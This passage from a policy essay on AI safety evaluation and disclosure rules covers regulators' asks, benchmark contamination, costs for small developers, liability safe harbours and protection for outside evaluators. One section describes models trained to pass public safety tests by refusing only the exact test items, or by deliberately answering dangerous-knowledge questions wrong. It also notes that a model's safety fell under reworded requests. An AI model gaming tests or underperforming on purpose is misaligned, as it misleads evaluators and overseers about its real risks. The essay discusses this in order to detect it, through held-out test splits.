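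Regulators should ask developers for fewer but more important things. They could require each developer to name the decision that a test informed and the result that would have changed it. A developer that can't do this has shown that the test didn't affect its decisions. The Code also expects developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, so an old benchmark that every model passes shouldn't be enough. Regulators should never treat an honest "not tested" as worse than a weak test, or developers will run weak tests just to have something to report.

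### Would developers train their models to pass?

Once a test is public, a developer can train a model on its questions. The model may then refuse the exact requests in a safety test and still answer similar ones. For a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer could train the model to get those particular questions wrong. Either way, the published score would make the model look safer than it is.

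Evaluators can detect whether a model has learned a public test by holding back part of it. For example, they could write 400 requests, publish a random 200 and keep the rest secret. If a model refuses 90% of the published requests and 70% of the secret ones, it has probably learned the published requests or very similar ones, because chance would produce a difference of more than about eight points only one time in twenty.

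Secret questions don't stay secret for ever, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record every question it receives. The Code addresses this by having companies promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. Evaluators can also run the test on their own computers, if the developer gives them the model, or replace some of the questions each time. Keeping questions secret in these ways costs money, and fewer people can check whether the questions are any good. An auditor who sees them under a confidentiality agreement could check them on behalf of everyone else.

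### Can small developers afford it?

Safety reporting may be harder for a start-up with ten employees than for a large company that can hire a team to do it. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a December panel that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure doesn't measure the cost of writing a safety report. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

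Current laws mostly spare small developers. California's fuller duties start at $500 million in revenue, and small and medium-sized companies that sign the EU's Code may give less detail in their Model Reports. Schruers' complaint therefore applies more strongly to rules on ordinary AI products than to the reporting duties for the most advanced models.

Exempting small companies is risky because attackers can use small models too. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, became much less safe when researchers reworded their requests. A public institute could help by running the same basic tests on every widely used open model. Small developers could then publish the results at almost no cost, and pay for their own tests only if they wanted to show something more.

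### What about lawsuits?

A company's lawyers may object to publishing a line such as "not run; no time before release", because someone harmed by the model could quote it in court. They may also advise against running a test if a bad result would prove that the company knew of a danger, so more disclosure could reduce testing.

Lawmakers could give developers a limited safe harbour that bars courts from treating an honest list of untested risks as proof of negligence. Developers would remain liable for harm their models cause and for false statements. The protection should not go much further, because a company that could avoid liability just by admitting it hadn't tested would have little reason to test.

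Outside researchers also need protection, since a developer could sue them or close their accounts. Companies that sign the Code already promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test models under its terms, as long as the evaluators avoid disrupting the service, don't misuse personal data and follow the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses. That procedure can't let the company block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger. The promise covers only companies that sign, but a law could extend similar protection to anyone who tests a public model in good faith. This would help most with developers that publish nothing and invite no outside testers.
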